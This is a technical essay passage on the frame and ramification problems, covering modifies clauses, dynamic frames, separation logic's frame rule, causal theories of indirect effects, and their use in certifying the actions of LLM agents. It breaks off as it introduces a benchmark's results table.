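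The third difficulty comes from object-oriented programming, where a class bundles data with the procedures that work on it, and a subclass inherits both and can add its own. Suppose the class of employees has a procedure for moving house that changes only the employee's address. In the subclass of married employees, the procedure should change the spouse's address too. But a program may use a married employee wherever it expects an employee, so the subclass's version must satisfy the original contract, which forbids changing the spouse's record. Dafny enforces this by requiring that what the subclass's version may modify be a subset of what the parent's version may modify, so the subclass can remove items from that set but can't add the spouse's address.

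### Listing the procedures for each part of the state

The remedy that Borgida and colleagues propose is explanation closure, carried over from actions to procedures. Authors write their postconditions loosely, and then state separately, for each part of the state, which procedures may change it. If p is the procedure call that has just run, the formula for enrolments is

[enrolled′(s, c) ≢ enrolled(s, c)] → p = enrolInCourse(s, c) ∨ p = dropCourse(s, c).

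In words, if a student's enrolment in a course has changed, somebody enrolled that student in that course or dropped them from it. The formulas for `size` and `limit` have the same form.

This handles all three difficulties. For `requestPlace`, the formula for enrolments gets another alternative, p = requestPlace(s, c) ∧ size(c) < limit(c), so the procedure can change an enrolment only when there is room. For `swapCourse`, the author joins the two loose postconditions, which don't conflict, and adds `swapCourse` to the formulas for enrolments and sizes. For the married employee, the formula for addresses allows a person's address to change when that person or their spouse moves.

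Adding a procedure can require changes to existing formulas. Suppose the university adds `cancelCourse(c)`, which removes all students from a course and sets its size to 0. If Ana is in Ethics, cancelling Ethics must change her enrolment, but the formula above does not allow `cancelCourse` to do that. No program can satisfy both requirements, so the author has to add the new procedure to the formulas for enrolments and sizes. The formulas for limits and addresses already prevent `cancelCourse` from changing those parts of the state, so they can stay as they are. With modifies clauses, the author would write one new clause and leave the old contracts unchanged.

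Borgida and colleagues see an advantage in this extra work, since going through the state part by part reminds people of things they forgot to specify. But someone specifying `cancelCourse` could still forget about sizes. The old formula for sizes would then require an empty course to keep its count of 29, so the specification would forbid the change they forgot to include.

Like the successor state axioms, the method works only in a closed system, here meaning that whoever writes the formulas knows every procedure that can run. If another team writes a procedure without seeing the formulas, or an administrator edits the database by hand, the formulas can be false. A modifies clause restricts only its own procedure, so it stays true whatever else people add. This matters for published code that strangers build on and for a calendar that accepts new apps.

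### Letting a program work out the frame

Borgida and colleagues also outline an algorithm that generates the closure formulas from preconditions and postconditions written in a restricted language. In *Framing the frame problem* (2015), Meyer wants to automate the whole job so that programmers can spend their effort on "truly interesting properties". Meyer's method uses a procedure's postcondition to infer what the procedure may change. It then computes what the code actually changes, allowing for two names that refer to the same object, and compares this with what the procedure may change.

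Niemann and colleagues doubt that full automation can work, because a postcondition often doesn't make the author's intention clear. In their phone model, the postcondition of `deleteReadMessages` requires all read messages to be in the trash and doesn't mention the inbox. But an invariant forbids a message from being in both places, so the messages must leave the inbox, which a literal "and nothing else changes" would prohibit. Their tool looks for such connections and classifies every property of the model as variable, unaffected or ambiguous. A person then decides about the ambiguous ones, which is less convenient than Meyer's method but necessary when the postcondition itself is unclear.

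Meyer treats the frame problem as a matter of stating, for each x, that x equals its old value. A reader who commented on his announcement raised a different objection, that the specification's author has no name for much of what needs protecting, such as data in unrelated classes or in subclasses that add their own features.

### Data the author cannot name

Leino's example is a computer game. A class `Sprite` represents anything that appears on the screen, and its procedure `updatePosition` may modify the coordinates x and y. Another programmer later adds a subclass, `Hero`, with variables for velocity. The hero's `updatePosition` has to change velocity as well as position, but the modifies clause in `Sprite` does not allow this, and its author could not have listed variables that did not yet exist.

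Modifies clauses become nearly useless if the repair lets every procedure change any variable that a subclass adds. Leino describes an aging monster whose drawing procedure checks that the monster's age is not zero, calls another procedure to get its strength, and divides the strength by the age. If that other procedure may also change the age, it could set the age to zero, and the division would fail.

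Another repair lets a subclass extend the clause of a single procedure, so that the hero's `updatePosition` "also modifies" the velocity. This lets errors through. Suppose a procedure for starting a new level sets the hero's velocity to zero and then calls `update`, which `Hero` inherits from `Sprite`. The clause for `update` doesn't list velocity, so a checker concludes that the velocity is still zero. But `update` calls the hero's `updatePosition`, which changes the velocity.

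Leino's solution is the data group, a named set of variables that later programmers can add to. `Sprite` declares a group `position` that contains x and y, and a larger group `attributes` that contains `position`. The clause for `updatePosition` becomes `modifies position`, and the clause for `update` becomes `modifies attributes`. `Hero` declares the velocity a member of `position`. Both procedures may now change it, and the checker catches the error in the new-level procedure. A stand-in variable represents the members of each group that are not yet visible to the checker, so `Sprite` can be checked before `Hero` is written.

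So an author can permit changes to unknown data, provided the author foresaw the need for a group and later programmers put their variables in the right one. JML's *Data Groups* adopts the idea, partly because groups let a public clause cover private variables without revealing them. Leino's paper considers only changes within one object, so it would not cover changes to the record of the employee's spouse. JML also lets a group include the fields of another object, which is the kind of link that case needs.

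Pointers cause a further problem. A pointer holds the memory address of other data, so two parts of a program can use different names for the same data. *Dynamic Frames* (Kassios, 2006) describes a module that presents a set of integers, S, to its users and stores the integers in a hidden array, L. The clause for its `insert` procedure is `modifies S`, which also covers L because S depends on it. Suppose a user of the module defines a variable y as the first number in the list that some pointer refers to. If the pointer refers to L, inserting a new number at the front of L changes y, although `modifies S` does not permit a change to y.

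Leino, Poetzsch-Heffter and Zhou (2002), in *Using Data Groups to Specify and Check Side Effects*, prevent such overlaps with two restrictions on how programs may share data. Kassios objects that restrictions of this kind rule out useful programs, and instead lets authors state in the specification that two pieces of data do not overlap. A dynamic frame is a variable that stands for a set of memory locations and can change as the program runs. A frame g frames a quantity D if D cannot change while the locations in g stay the same. Let Δf mean that a procedure changes no existing location outside the frame f. Kassios (2011), in *The dynamic frames theory*, then proves that

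Δf ∧ (g frames D) ∧ (f and g have no location in common) → D′ = D.

The procedure changes nothing outside f, and g lies outside f, so the locations in g stay the same. D depends only on those locations, so D stays the same too.

This theorem lets two people divide a proof without knowing each other's data. In one of Kassios's examples, a module stores a fraction as a hidden numerator and denominator and provides a procedure that doubles it. The module's author proves that doubling changes nothing outside f, without knowing what else the program contains. A programmer who uses the module alongside a variable x proves that x depends only on g and that g does not overlap f, without knowing which variables f covers. To keep the frames disjoint as the program runs, Kassios allows f to grow only by taking in newly allocated memory. Dafny supports this style of specification, and Diffblue's *Code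 Contracts Transformation Specification* describes a checker for C programs that uses a method inspired by it. The drawback is that specification writers must keep stating which frames are disjoint, which the frame rule of separation logic was designed to make less necessary.

A dynamic frame protects locations, even if no one has named what they hold. Ben's notes on the 12 May meeting had no fluent in the calendar's state vocabulary, so the strict bound did not cover their deletion. If the notes are in memory outside the frame of `cancel`, Δf protects them anyway. But if the calendar stores them in the meeting's record and `cancel` may change the whole record, the bound still allows the agent to delete them.

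## Separation logic: proving that untouched state is preserved

Separation logic, which is a few years older than dynamic frames, builds disjointness into the notation. Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed it around 2000 for programs that work with pointers. Its central rule, the "frame rule", lets someone prove what a command does to the memory it uses and conclude that all other memory stays the same. O'Hearn (2015) explains in *From Categorical Logic to Facebook Engineering* that the rule is named after the frame problem in artificial intelligence.

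### Two names for one cell

The programs here have variables and a heap, which is a collection of memory cells, each with an address and a value. A variable such as x can hold an address, and the command `[x] := 4` puts 4 into the cell at that address. A triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true when the command C starts, the postcondition Q is true when C finishes.

Suppose the cell at y contains 3. To show that it still does after `[x] := 4`, one might use an older principle, the rule of constancy:

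from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R}, if C changes no variable that R mentions.

The command changes the contents of the cell but no variable, since x still holds the same address. So the rule allows R to be "the cell at y contains 3" and lets us conclude that the cell still contains 3 afterwards. But if x and y hold the same address, which programmers call aliasing, the write through x has replaced the 3 with a 4.

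Ruling out aliasing by hand quickly becomes tedious. Reynolds's 2002 survey *Separation Logic* gives the example of a short program that reverses a linked list by moving its items one at a time onto a second list. The program goes wrong if the two lists share a cell, so its invariant has to rule that out. If a third list must survive, the invariant needs another clause saying that it shares no cells with either of the first two. With ten separate data structures, the invariant would have to rule out sharing between 45 pairs.

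### The separating conjunction and the frame rule

Separation logic has three basic ways of describing a heap:

- emp means that the heap has no cells.
- x ↦ v means that the heap has exactly one cell, which is at address x and contains v. Writing x ↦ − leaves the value open.
- P * Q, the separating conjunction, means that the heap splits into two parts with no cell in common, where P is true of one part and Q of the other.

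The table shows what some assertions mean when x is 10 and y is 20.

| Assertion | Heaps that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| x ↦ 1 | only the heap whose single cell, 10, contains 1 |
| x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 3 | only the heap with two cells, where cell 10 contains 1 and cell 20 contains 3 |
| x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 | none, because cell 10 can't be in both parts |
| x ↦ 1 ∧ y ↦ 3 | none, because a single cell can't have both addresses |
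| x ↦ 1 * true | every heap in which cell 10 contains 1 |

Unlike ordinary "and", the separating conjunction (*) doesn't let us drop one half. The assertion x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 3 doesn't imply x ↦ 1, because x ↦ 1 describes a heap with only that cell. So we can't discard a cell during a proof by leaving it out of the assertion.

O'Hearn's frame rule is the rule of constancy with * in place of ∧:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, if C changes no variable free in R.

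A variable is free in R if R refers to its current value. O'Hearn called the variables and cells that C uses the footprint of C. R, the frame, describes memory outside the footprint. Proving something about the footprint alone and then extending the result to include R is called local reasoning.

For `[x] := 4`, the local triple is

{x ↦ −} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}.

With y ↦ 3 as the frame, the rule gives

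{x ↦ − * y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}.

If x is 10 and y is 20, the heap has two cells. The command writes to cell 10, and cell 20 still contains 3. If x and y are both 10, there is only one cell, and it can't be split in two. The precondition is then false, so anyone using the triple must first establish that the addresses differ. With ∧ instead of *, a single cell at address 10 containing 3 would satisfy the precondition, but the postcondition would be false after the write.

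The frame can describe ten thousand cells, or data added to the program later. A modifies clause also covers data its author has never seen, but it identifies cells by name, and one cell can have several names. According to Reynolds, Yang proved that the frame rule is complete in one respect. If all we know about a command is one valid triple, the frame rule and three routine rules can derive every other triple that follows from it.

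### Why the rule is sound

A program faults when it uses an address that has no cell, for example one it has already freed. In separation logic, {P} C {Q} is valid only if C never faults when it starts in a heap that satisfies P.

Without this condition, {emp} [x] := 4 {true} would be valid, because in an empty heap the command never finishes and so can't violate its postcondition. Adding the frame x ↦ 3 would then produce {x ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 3 * true}, which is false because the cell contains 4 at the end.

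With the condition in place, the precondition has to include every cell that C uses, apart from cells that C allocates itself. The frame rule then follows from two facts about how programs run:

- **Safety monotonicity.** If C doesn't fault in some heap, it doesn't fault in a larger heap that contains it.
- **The frame property.** If C doesn't fault in a small heap, anything it does in a larger heap is something it could have done in the small one, with the extra cells unchanged.

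Suppose that {P} C {Q} is valid and that P * R is true of a heap h. Then h splits into a part h₀ that satisfies P and a part h₁ that satisfies R. C can't fault in h₀, because the triple is valid, so by safety monotonicity it can't fault in h. If C finishes, the frame property implies that the final heap consists of h₁ and some heap h₀′ that C could have produced from h₀ alone. Q is true of h₀′ because the triple is valid. R is still true of h₁ because neither the cells in h₁ nor the variables R refers to have changed. So Q * R is true of the final heap.

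The frame property would fail if memory that a program doesn't use could affect its behavior. For instance, if new cells always got the lowest free address, extra cells elsewhere could change which address a program received, and the program could behave differently as a result. Separation logic therefore assumes that a new cell may get any free address.

None of this depends on memory in particular. Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang, in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, replace heaps with a separation algebra, meaning any set of states with an operation • that joins compatible pieces. The order of joining must not matter, there must be an empty piece, and taking a piece away must leave only one possible remainder. An action f is local if, for all compatible pieces σ₁ and σ₂,

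f(σ₁ • σ₂) ⊑ f(σ₁) * {σ₂}.

In words, anything f can do to the two pieces together, it can also do by acting on the first alone and leaving the second unchanged. This condition combines safety monotonicity and the frame property, and an action satisfies it exactly when the frame rule is sound for that action.

Their example of a nonlocal action sets every existing cell to 0. In a heap with one cell containing 2, it changes that cell. If the heap has a second such cell, the action changes that one too, whereas a local action would have left it alone. Commands that delete everything in a folder or reset a whole mail account, as Ash did, are similar because what they destroy depends on what is there.

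The ban on faults makes simple proofs harder. *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) points out that even {true} C {true} need not be valid, so nobody can prove anything about a program without first showing that it uses memory correctly. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) describes an alternative for memory-safe languages. In these languages, a program can reach only cells it has a reference to, directly or through other cells. This makes its operations local, and a modified frame rule holds even for programs that may run into errors.

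### When data structures overlap

Disjointness is a strong requirement. Reynolds gives the example of a procedure that copies a tree by copying the left branch and then the right. If the branches share no cells, the frame rule shows that copying the left one leaves the right one intact, so the proof succeeds. The procedure is also correct when the branches share cells, but the proof fails. The contract guarantees only that the left branch represents the same data afterwards. It doesn't rule out rearranging the shared cells in a way that preserves the left branch and ruins the right one, although the actual procedure never does this.

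Reynolds repairs the contract by adding a variable p that stands for any assertion, and requiring that if p was true of the old memory before the copying, it is still true of that memory afterwards. This works, but it amounts to writing "and nothing else changes" by hand again. Chu and Jaffar, in *Local Reasoning on Recursive Data Structures*, also observe that separation logic does not easily handle shared or cyclic data structures.

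Sharing is easier to handle when procedures only read. Calcagno and colleagues describe heaps in which each holder of a cell has a fraction of the permission to use it, and the fractions add up to at most 1. Two procedures with a half each can both read the cell, and both must have the same value for it. Writing requires the whole permission, so neither can change the cell while the other relies on it.

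### Letting a program find the frame

No program can decide whether an arbitrary triple is valid. Let C be a program that takes no input and doesn't use the heap. Then {emp} C {false} is valid exactly when C runs forever, since no final state satisfies false. A program that decided every triple would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Automatic tools work with a restricted set of assertions instead. Smallfoot, the first verification tool for separation logic, used symbolic heaps, which are essentially facts about cells, lists and trees, joined by *. O'Hearn credits Josh Berdine and Cristiano Calcagno with showing that this fragment is decidable. A tool can therefore always determine whether one symbolic heap implies another, a question that comes up at each step of a proof. Smallfoot's users still had to write the contracts and loop invariants themselves.

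To apply the frame rule at a procedure call, a tool has to work out what the frame is. Let A describe the memory at the point of the call, and B the precondition of the procedure. Frame inference looks for an F such that

A ⊢ B * F,

where ⊢ means "implies". If A is tree(i) * tree(j) and the procedure needs only tree(i) in order to delete it, then F is tree(j), which the tool carries past the call unchanged.

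Sometimes A doesn't contain everything that the procedure needs. Abduction, a term that O'Hearn traces to the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of how scientists form hypotheses, looks for the missing part M. Bi-abduction looks for both at once:

A * M ⊢ B * F.

Suppose a procedure contains the command `[x] := 4`, which requires x ↦ −, but the tool has established only y ↦ 3 at that point. One solution is to let the missing state M be x ↦ − and the frame F be y ↦ 3. The tool then adds M to the procedure's precondition and concludes that the cell at y keeps its value. But M is a hypothesis, and it could instead be that x and y are the same address and no cell is missing. F is then emp, and the command overwrites the 3. An inferred contract therefore holds only for the case the tool assumed, which in the first solution is that x and y are different addresses.

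Bi-abduction made the method practical for large programs because it needs no contracts from programmers. *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, by Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, presents an analysis that uses it to examine each procedure separately, so editing one procedure does not require analyzing the whole program again. Calcagno and Distefano founded a company around the idea, and Facebook acquired it in 2013. According to O'Hearn, by 2015 Facebook's tool Infer was checking thousands of changes to the company's mobile apps a month, which involved millions of frame inference and abduction problems, and each month developers were fixing hundreds of the potential bugs it reported before the code reached users. The tool inferred frames while looking for particular faults, such as memory leaks and the use of null pointers, but it did not check whether a change to an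 app had unwanted effects.

Language models can now propose the contracts too. In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026) had models write contracts for 1,159 functions in two large C++ libraries, and tested each contract by running the function on many generated inputs. The best model wrote a passing contract for 86% of the functions in one library and 78% in the other. These tests can refute a contract but can't prove it. They apparently check only the cells that the contract mentions, so a function that also wrote to another cell would pass, although its contract would not be a valid triple. Few of the contracts relied on separation logic. Of the 554 that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote for one of the libraries and that were counted as valid, only 65 used separation logic operators.

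### Random choices and comparisons between runs

Recent work extends the frame rule to programs that make random choices, as agents built on language models usually do. In probabilistic separation logic, P * Q means that P and Q are true of statistically independent parts of the state. Suppose X and Y record two separate fair coin tosses, and a command reverses the value of X. By the frame rule, Y is still a fair coin toss and still independent of X. If Y were a copy of X, the rule would not apply, because the two variables would not be independent even though they are stored in different places in memory.

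Earlier versions of the probabilistic frame rule had three side conditions, two of them specific to probability. Jereb and Simpson (2025), in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, prove a version that needs only the familiar condition that the command must not change variables in the frame. To do this, they again require valid triples to exclude faults, and they show by counterexample that the rule fails otherwise. Their programming language has variables and loops but no pointers, and they leave a full set of proof rules for later work.

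Other properties concern several runs of a program. For instance, checking whether the visible calendar reveals what is in a private note requires comparing runs in which only the note differs. In *Hyper Separation Logic*, Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026) extend the separating conjunction from single states to sets of states, so that a frame can describe a relation between runs. The frame must not assert that some run exists, because the command might loop forever and leave no final state for that run. The frame must also exclude error states, and as usual the command must not change the frame's variables. They proved their results in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs.

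### Cells in a calendar

To apply the frame rule to the meeting, treat each of the 19 fluents as a cell. If cancelling a date uses only one of them, its local triple is

{cancelled(12 May) ↦ false} cancel(12 May) {cancelled(12 May) ↦ true}.

The frame rule then preserves the other 18, as the successor state axioms could. Unlike those axioms, but like a dynamic frame, it also protects data that has no fluent, such as Ben's notes. If the calendar deletes the notes when it cancels the date, the triple is invalid because the command uses a cell missing from the precondition. An attempt to prove the triple would have to examine everything the command does, so it would fail and reveal that the notes were at risk.

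The series title is aliased, because "the title on 12 May" and "the title on 19 May" are two names for one cell. An agent that renames the meeting on 12 May and assumes the titles on other dates are separate makes the same mistake as a programmer who writes through x and forgets that y points to the same cell.

Rooms are harder because several teams share them. Suppose that `assignRoom` succeeds only if nobody else has booked the room, and that the calendar stores bookings but keeps no record of free rooms. The action works on a calendar with no other bookings, but fails if the calendar also contains another team's booking for that room. Because this extra state causes a fault, the action isn't local and the frame rule doesn't apply to it.

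Calcagno and colleagues treat the same difficulty in Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. If each place can hold only one token, a token can move only to an empty place. Moves are not local if the state lists only the occupied places, but they become local if it also records which places are empty. For the calendar, this means giving each combination of room and time its own cell, which contains either "free" or the name of a meeting. An agent must then have that cell in its footprint to book the room, and no other agent can have it at the same time.

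If the server emails the guests about a cancellation, the footprint also includes `notified(Ana)` and `notified(Ben)`, so the rule correctly protects 16 cells instead of 18. But the emails may trigger further changes, such as an automatic reply or a rule in Ben's mail program that frees his afternoon. The cells changed this way also belong to the footprint, and the person who writes the triple may not know they exist.

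A programming language's definition specifies what each command does, and therefore what it can touch. Online services usually have no comparable definition. If someone writes the triple for `cancel` without knowing about the emails, no fault occurs when the server sends them. The triple is false, and applying the frame rule to it produces more false triples. Separation logic therefore improves on successor state axioms only if someone proves the triple from the calendar's code rather than copying it from the documentation.

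Programmers face a similar problem when they call code written in a less strict language. The types in the language Cogent prevent unwanted aliasing, but Cogent programs can call C functions, and C does not prevent it. In *Uniqueness is Separation*, O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2023) set out three conditions that every such function must meet. It must free any memory it received and does not return, take new memory only from free space, and leave all other memory unmodified. They call the last condition "inertia". They also sketch a proof that a single separation logic triple implies all three, but someone still has to prove that triple for each C function.

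Separation logic also handles actions that happen at the same time, provided their footprints are disjoint. Its concurrency rule lets us infer from the triples {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} that if C₁ and C₂ run at the same time from a state satisfying P₁ * P₂, they end in one satisfying Q₁ * Q₂. If Ben renames the series while the agent cancels a date, both changes happen as intended because they use different cells. Calcagno and colleagues prove that this rule is sound for any separation algebra, provided that every basic command is local.

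### From single actions to plans

*Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) presents a logic with a frame rule for checking the sequences of actions that AI planning programs produce, and proves the logic sound in the proof assistant Agda. A state in this logic marks some facts as true and others as false, and leaves out the rest. The frame rule can add a fact to both the precondition and the postcondition of an action if neither mentions it.

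This works for single actions but can fail for plans. In an example from Hill and colleagues, one action makes "block a is clear" false and "block b is clear" true, and a second action makes "block a is clear" true again. A summary of the two steps can say that block a is clear at the start and end, and leave out block b. Applying the frame rule to this summary would let someone conclude that if block b is covered at the start, it is covered at the end, even though the first action cleared it. Hill and colleagues therefore restrict the rule to single actions. Using it on a whole plan would require checking that no step mentions the added fact.

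Ordinary separation logic avoids this problem because a command that changes a cell must have the cell in its precondition, and a proof can't drop the cell later. In the calendar example, the problem arises if an agent moves the meeting to 11:00, which sends Ana a notice, and then moves it back. A report that compares only the meeting times before and after would show no change, but it would be wrong to infer that Ana has heard nothing.

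### Certificates for agent actions

Two proposals from 2026 bring footprints to agents built on language models. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* gives each agent role a footprint, which is a set of fields in a shared state. An agent receives only those fields of the state, and it can't see what other agents see or propose. One agent can influence another only if the system accepts the first agent's proposal and the change touches a field in both footprints.

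These limits follow from the paper's definition of an agent, and they apply whether the agent is a language model, an ordinary program or a person at a keyboard. In a real system, the agent has to fit that definition. If an agent calls a tool that reads a field outside the footprint, information from that field enters the agent's output and the guarantee no longer holds. The calendar's title would also need care, because a role with access to one date would have access to the title on all of them.

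In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a language model proposes actions and a small separate program decides whether to carry them out. Each action has a precondition and a postcondition, written in the proof language Lean. The program checks the precondition, performs the action, checks the postcondition, and issues a certificate. If each action starts in the state where the last one ended, the chain of certificates shows that every step met its conditions. Lean has checked the proof of this.

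Koomullil tested the precondition check on file operations. The conditions included whether a file was inside the permitted folder, who owned it, how old it was, and how many files the agent had already deleted. GPT-5, the model in the test, almost always refused malicious instructions, so the experimenters inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into its runs. The check blocked 12 of them (67%), well short of Koomullil's 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The check blocked none of 6 legitimate deletions and similar changes.

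All six misses satisfied the conditions as written. Five were deletions within the permitted number, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, which no condition on moving prohibited. So the theorem held throughout, but it guarantees only that actions meet the stated conditions. Koomullil likewise notes that the proof needs no extra axioms, but that this does not show that people have chosen the right conditions.

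The certificates in that test don't use a frame rule, so their postconditions require other files to stay the same only if someone writes that in. Koomullil proposes that each certificate instead state only what its action reads and writes, with a frame rule to fit it into a larger context. This proposal is only sketched in a few lines, without a theorem or a test. To turn it into a proof, someone would have to show that each tool is local. For a tool that runs on another company's server, they would have to prove this about code the agent's owner may never have seen.

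## Indirect effects and hidden rules

Suppose the calendar itself enforces two rules: a cancelled date holds no room, and everyone invited to a cancelled date has received a notice. Cancelling 12 May now releases room 204 and sends messages to Ana and Ben, although the effect axiom for `cancel(d)` includes neither rooms nor notices. Each of the 20 frame axioms paired an action with a kind of fluent it leaves unchanged. The two that paired cancelling with rooms and with notices are now false.

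The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects from general rules about the environment, without writing them into the description of every action. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, gives an example of a long chain of such effects. Somebody flips a switch and a light goes out, a person in the dark room walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

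In principle, whoever describes an action could list every indirect effect by hand. Thielscher counts the cases this would take for a main switch that feeds n branch circuits, each with its own switch and bulb. Which bulbs light up depends on which branch switches are closed, so the description needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate cases, or 2,048 for ten branches. Adding a single rule may mean rewriting them all. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) gives an example from programming. The rule for aliasing takes one sentence to state, but in a large C program it is hard to find all the pointers that one change affects.

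### Why "change as little as possible" fails

An obvious shortcut is to write the rules as ordinary formulas and assume that nothing changes unless the action or the rules require it. Winslett made this precise in 1988 by defining which states can result from an action. Such a state must contain the action's direct effects and satisfy the rules, and no other state that does both may change only some of the facts that this one changes.

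Vladimir Lifschitz's lamp is a counterexample. The lamp has two switches and is on exactly when both are in the same position. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is up, and the lamp is off. Somebody then flips switch 1 up.

| State | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | down | up | off | |
| Expected result | up | up | on | switch 1 and the lamp |
| Unwanted result | up | down | off | switch 1 and switch 2 |

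In the unwanted result, switch 2 has jumped by itself and the lamp has stayed off. Both results satisfy the rule, and neither set of changes contains the other, so Winslett's definition accepts both.

The same problem arises with the calendar. After the cancellation, everyone invited on 12 May must have received a notice. The agent can satisfy this rule by notifying Ana and Ben, or by removing them from the guest list so that nobody is left to notify.

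Lifschitz's own remedy was to sort the fluents into two classes and apply the law of inertia to only one of them. The switches keep their positions by default, but the lamp doesn't stay on or off by default. Thielscher argues that some fluents don't fit permanently into either class.

### Rules with a direction

The formula for the lamp holds in every possible state, but it doesn't specify what causes what. If switch 1 is up and the lamp is off, we can infer that switch 2 is down, but the lamp being off doesn't cause the switch to be down. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) therefore adds a predicate to the situation calculus, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes p to have the truth value v in situation s. This predicate lets us write that both switches being up causes the lamp to be on.

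McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, put the same idea into a test for possible results. They write a rule as φ ⇒ ψ, which allows a step from φ to ψ but not from "not ψ" to "not φ". Let S be the old state, E the direct effects of the action, and C the set of rules. A state S′ is a possible result if

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}.

Here L is any fact or its negation, S ∩ S′ is what the two states have in common, and ⊢_C means that L follows by logic and the rules in C. In words, everything true in the new state must have been true already, have been made true by the action, or follow from such facts by a rule.

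The rules for the lamp are "same position ⇒ lamp on" and "different positions ⇒ lamp off". In the expected result, switch 2 is up because it was up before, switch 1 is up because somebody flipped it, and the lamp is on because of the first rule. The test rejects the unwanted result because nothing accounts for the new position of switch 2. The action didn't produce it, and no rule has a switch's position as its conclusion.

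A rule's direction also matters when an action conflicts with it. Suppose 12 May is already cancelled and the agent calls `assignRoom(12 May, 204)`. If "a cancelled date holds no room" is an ordinary formula, minimal change can satisfy it by reinstating the meeting. Under the directed rule, nothing could have caused the meeting to be reinstated, so no state passes the test and the action is impossible. In Thielscher's version, a rule that dead turkeys don't walk should not let a hunter revive a turkey by enticing it to walk.

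Someone still has to decide whether each rule causes further changes or prevents the action. McCain and Turner imagine an emperor who decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. If the second block is yellow and somebody paints the first one yellow, the decree could mean that the second block changes color or that the painting is impossible. They can express either reading, but the decree doesn't settle which is right. A calendar that allows one meeting per room has the same ambiguity, since a second booking might fail or might remove the first meeting. An agent that guesses wrong could cause a side effect when it expected an error message.

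Thielscher's method makes an action's direct change first, then applies causal relationships one at a time until the state satisfies every rule, so it handles long chains of effects. Each relationship has the form "a change in this fluent causes a change in that one, provided some condition holds". The program must also record which changes it has made. Suppose a spring prevents two switches from both being closed, so that closing either one opens the other. If one is closed and somebody closes the other, the direct change produces a state with both closed, and that state alone doesn't show which switch was just moved.

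People supply the rules and a list of which fluents can influence which others, and a procedure generates these relationships from them. The circuit with ten branches needs 40 relationships instead of 2,048 cases.

### Compiling rules into successor state axioms

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, shows how to build indirect effects into successor state axioms, so that nobody has to compute them step by step later. The procedure treats a rule as one more way for the fluent on its right-hand side to change. For the calendar's rule about notices, this first gives

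notified(p, δ(s, a)) ≡ notified(p, s) ∨ ∃d [cancelled(d, δ(s, a)) ∧ p ∈ guests(d, δ(s, a))],

where p ∈ guests(d, s) means that p is on the guest list for date d. The right-hand side still refers to the new state, so the next step replaces those parts using the axioms for `cancelled(d)` and `guests(d)`. If the old state already satisfied the rule, the result simplifies to

notified(p, δ(s, a)) ≡ notified(p, s) ∨ ∃d [a = cancel(d) ∧ p ∈ guests(d, s)].

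After an action, a person has received a notice if and only if they had already received one or the action cancelled a date to which they were invited. With this axiom, the agent can prove that cancelling 12 May breaks the strict bound.

McIlraith's example is the water supply of a power plant, with the rule that water flows if the power supply and pump are working and the pump is on. Turning on the pump has three minimal outcomes: water flows, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks. The procedure keeps only the first because the rule can change only what is on its right-hand side, which is the flow of water.

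Three conditions apply. First, the fluents must fall into layers, each depending only on those below it, so there can be no loops. Second, the list of effects must be complete, as in Reiter's recipe, and so must the list of rules. Third, no possible action may make a fluent both true and false, so `assignRoom` needs a precondition that the date is still on. McIlraith considers the second condition reasonable for industrial equipment with a fixed number of parts in a controlled environment. Even there, the axioms can get very long, in which case McIlraith suggests stopping before the final substitution.

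Loops are easy to create by accident. One administrator might make cancelled dates release their rooms, while another makes the calendar cancel any date without a room. Lin's later compiler accepts loops but can leave their effects undetermined. In this example, even if the agent only renames the series, the axioms would allow 12 May to be cancelled and lose its room, with each change causing the other.

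### What agents do when they can't see the rules

All these methods start from rules that somebody has supplied. Thielscher points out that no method can derive an indirect effect if nothing in the description hints at it. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents in that position. The tests ran on a developer copy of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, IT faults and staff accounts. The copy contained more than 4,000 business rules, which typically set one value when others meet a condition, and 55 workflows, which can run through many steps. Of the 234 test tasks, 50 were jobs for an agent to carry out. In the rest, a model had to find a broken constraint in a recorded run (50 tasks), predict what a series of actions would change (67), or infer the actions from the changes (67).

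Two of the workflows produce a cascade. The first lowers a person's security clearance by one level when their equipment changes and they hold more than three assets. The second runs when a clearance changes and takes away any asset that requires a higher level. The agent has no information about either workflow, but it does have the rule that it must not give people assets above their clearance.

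Say a user has clearance 3 and three assets, and the agent has to assign two more, D and E, which both require clearance 3. D is the user's fourth asset, so assigning it lowers the user's clearance to 2, and the second workflow then removes D. Assigning E now breaks the constraint, even though both assignments looked permissible and the agent received only two messages, both reporting success. The workflows form a loop, since assets affect clearance and clearance affects assets, so McIlraith's procedure would not apply to them directly.

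Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 jobs twice. In one setting the agent got only the ordinary responses from its tools, and in the other it also got the audit log, which lists every changed field with its old and new values. "Safe" in the table means that the agent reached the goal and broke no constraint.

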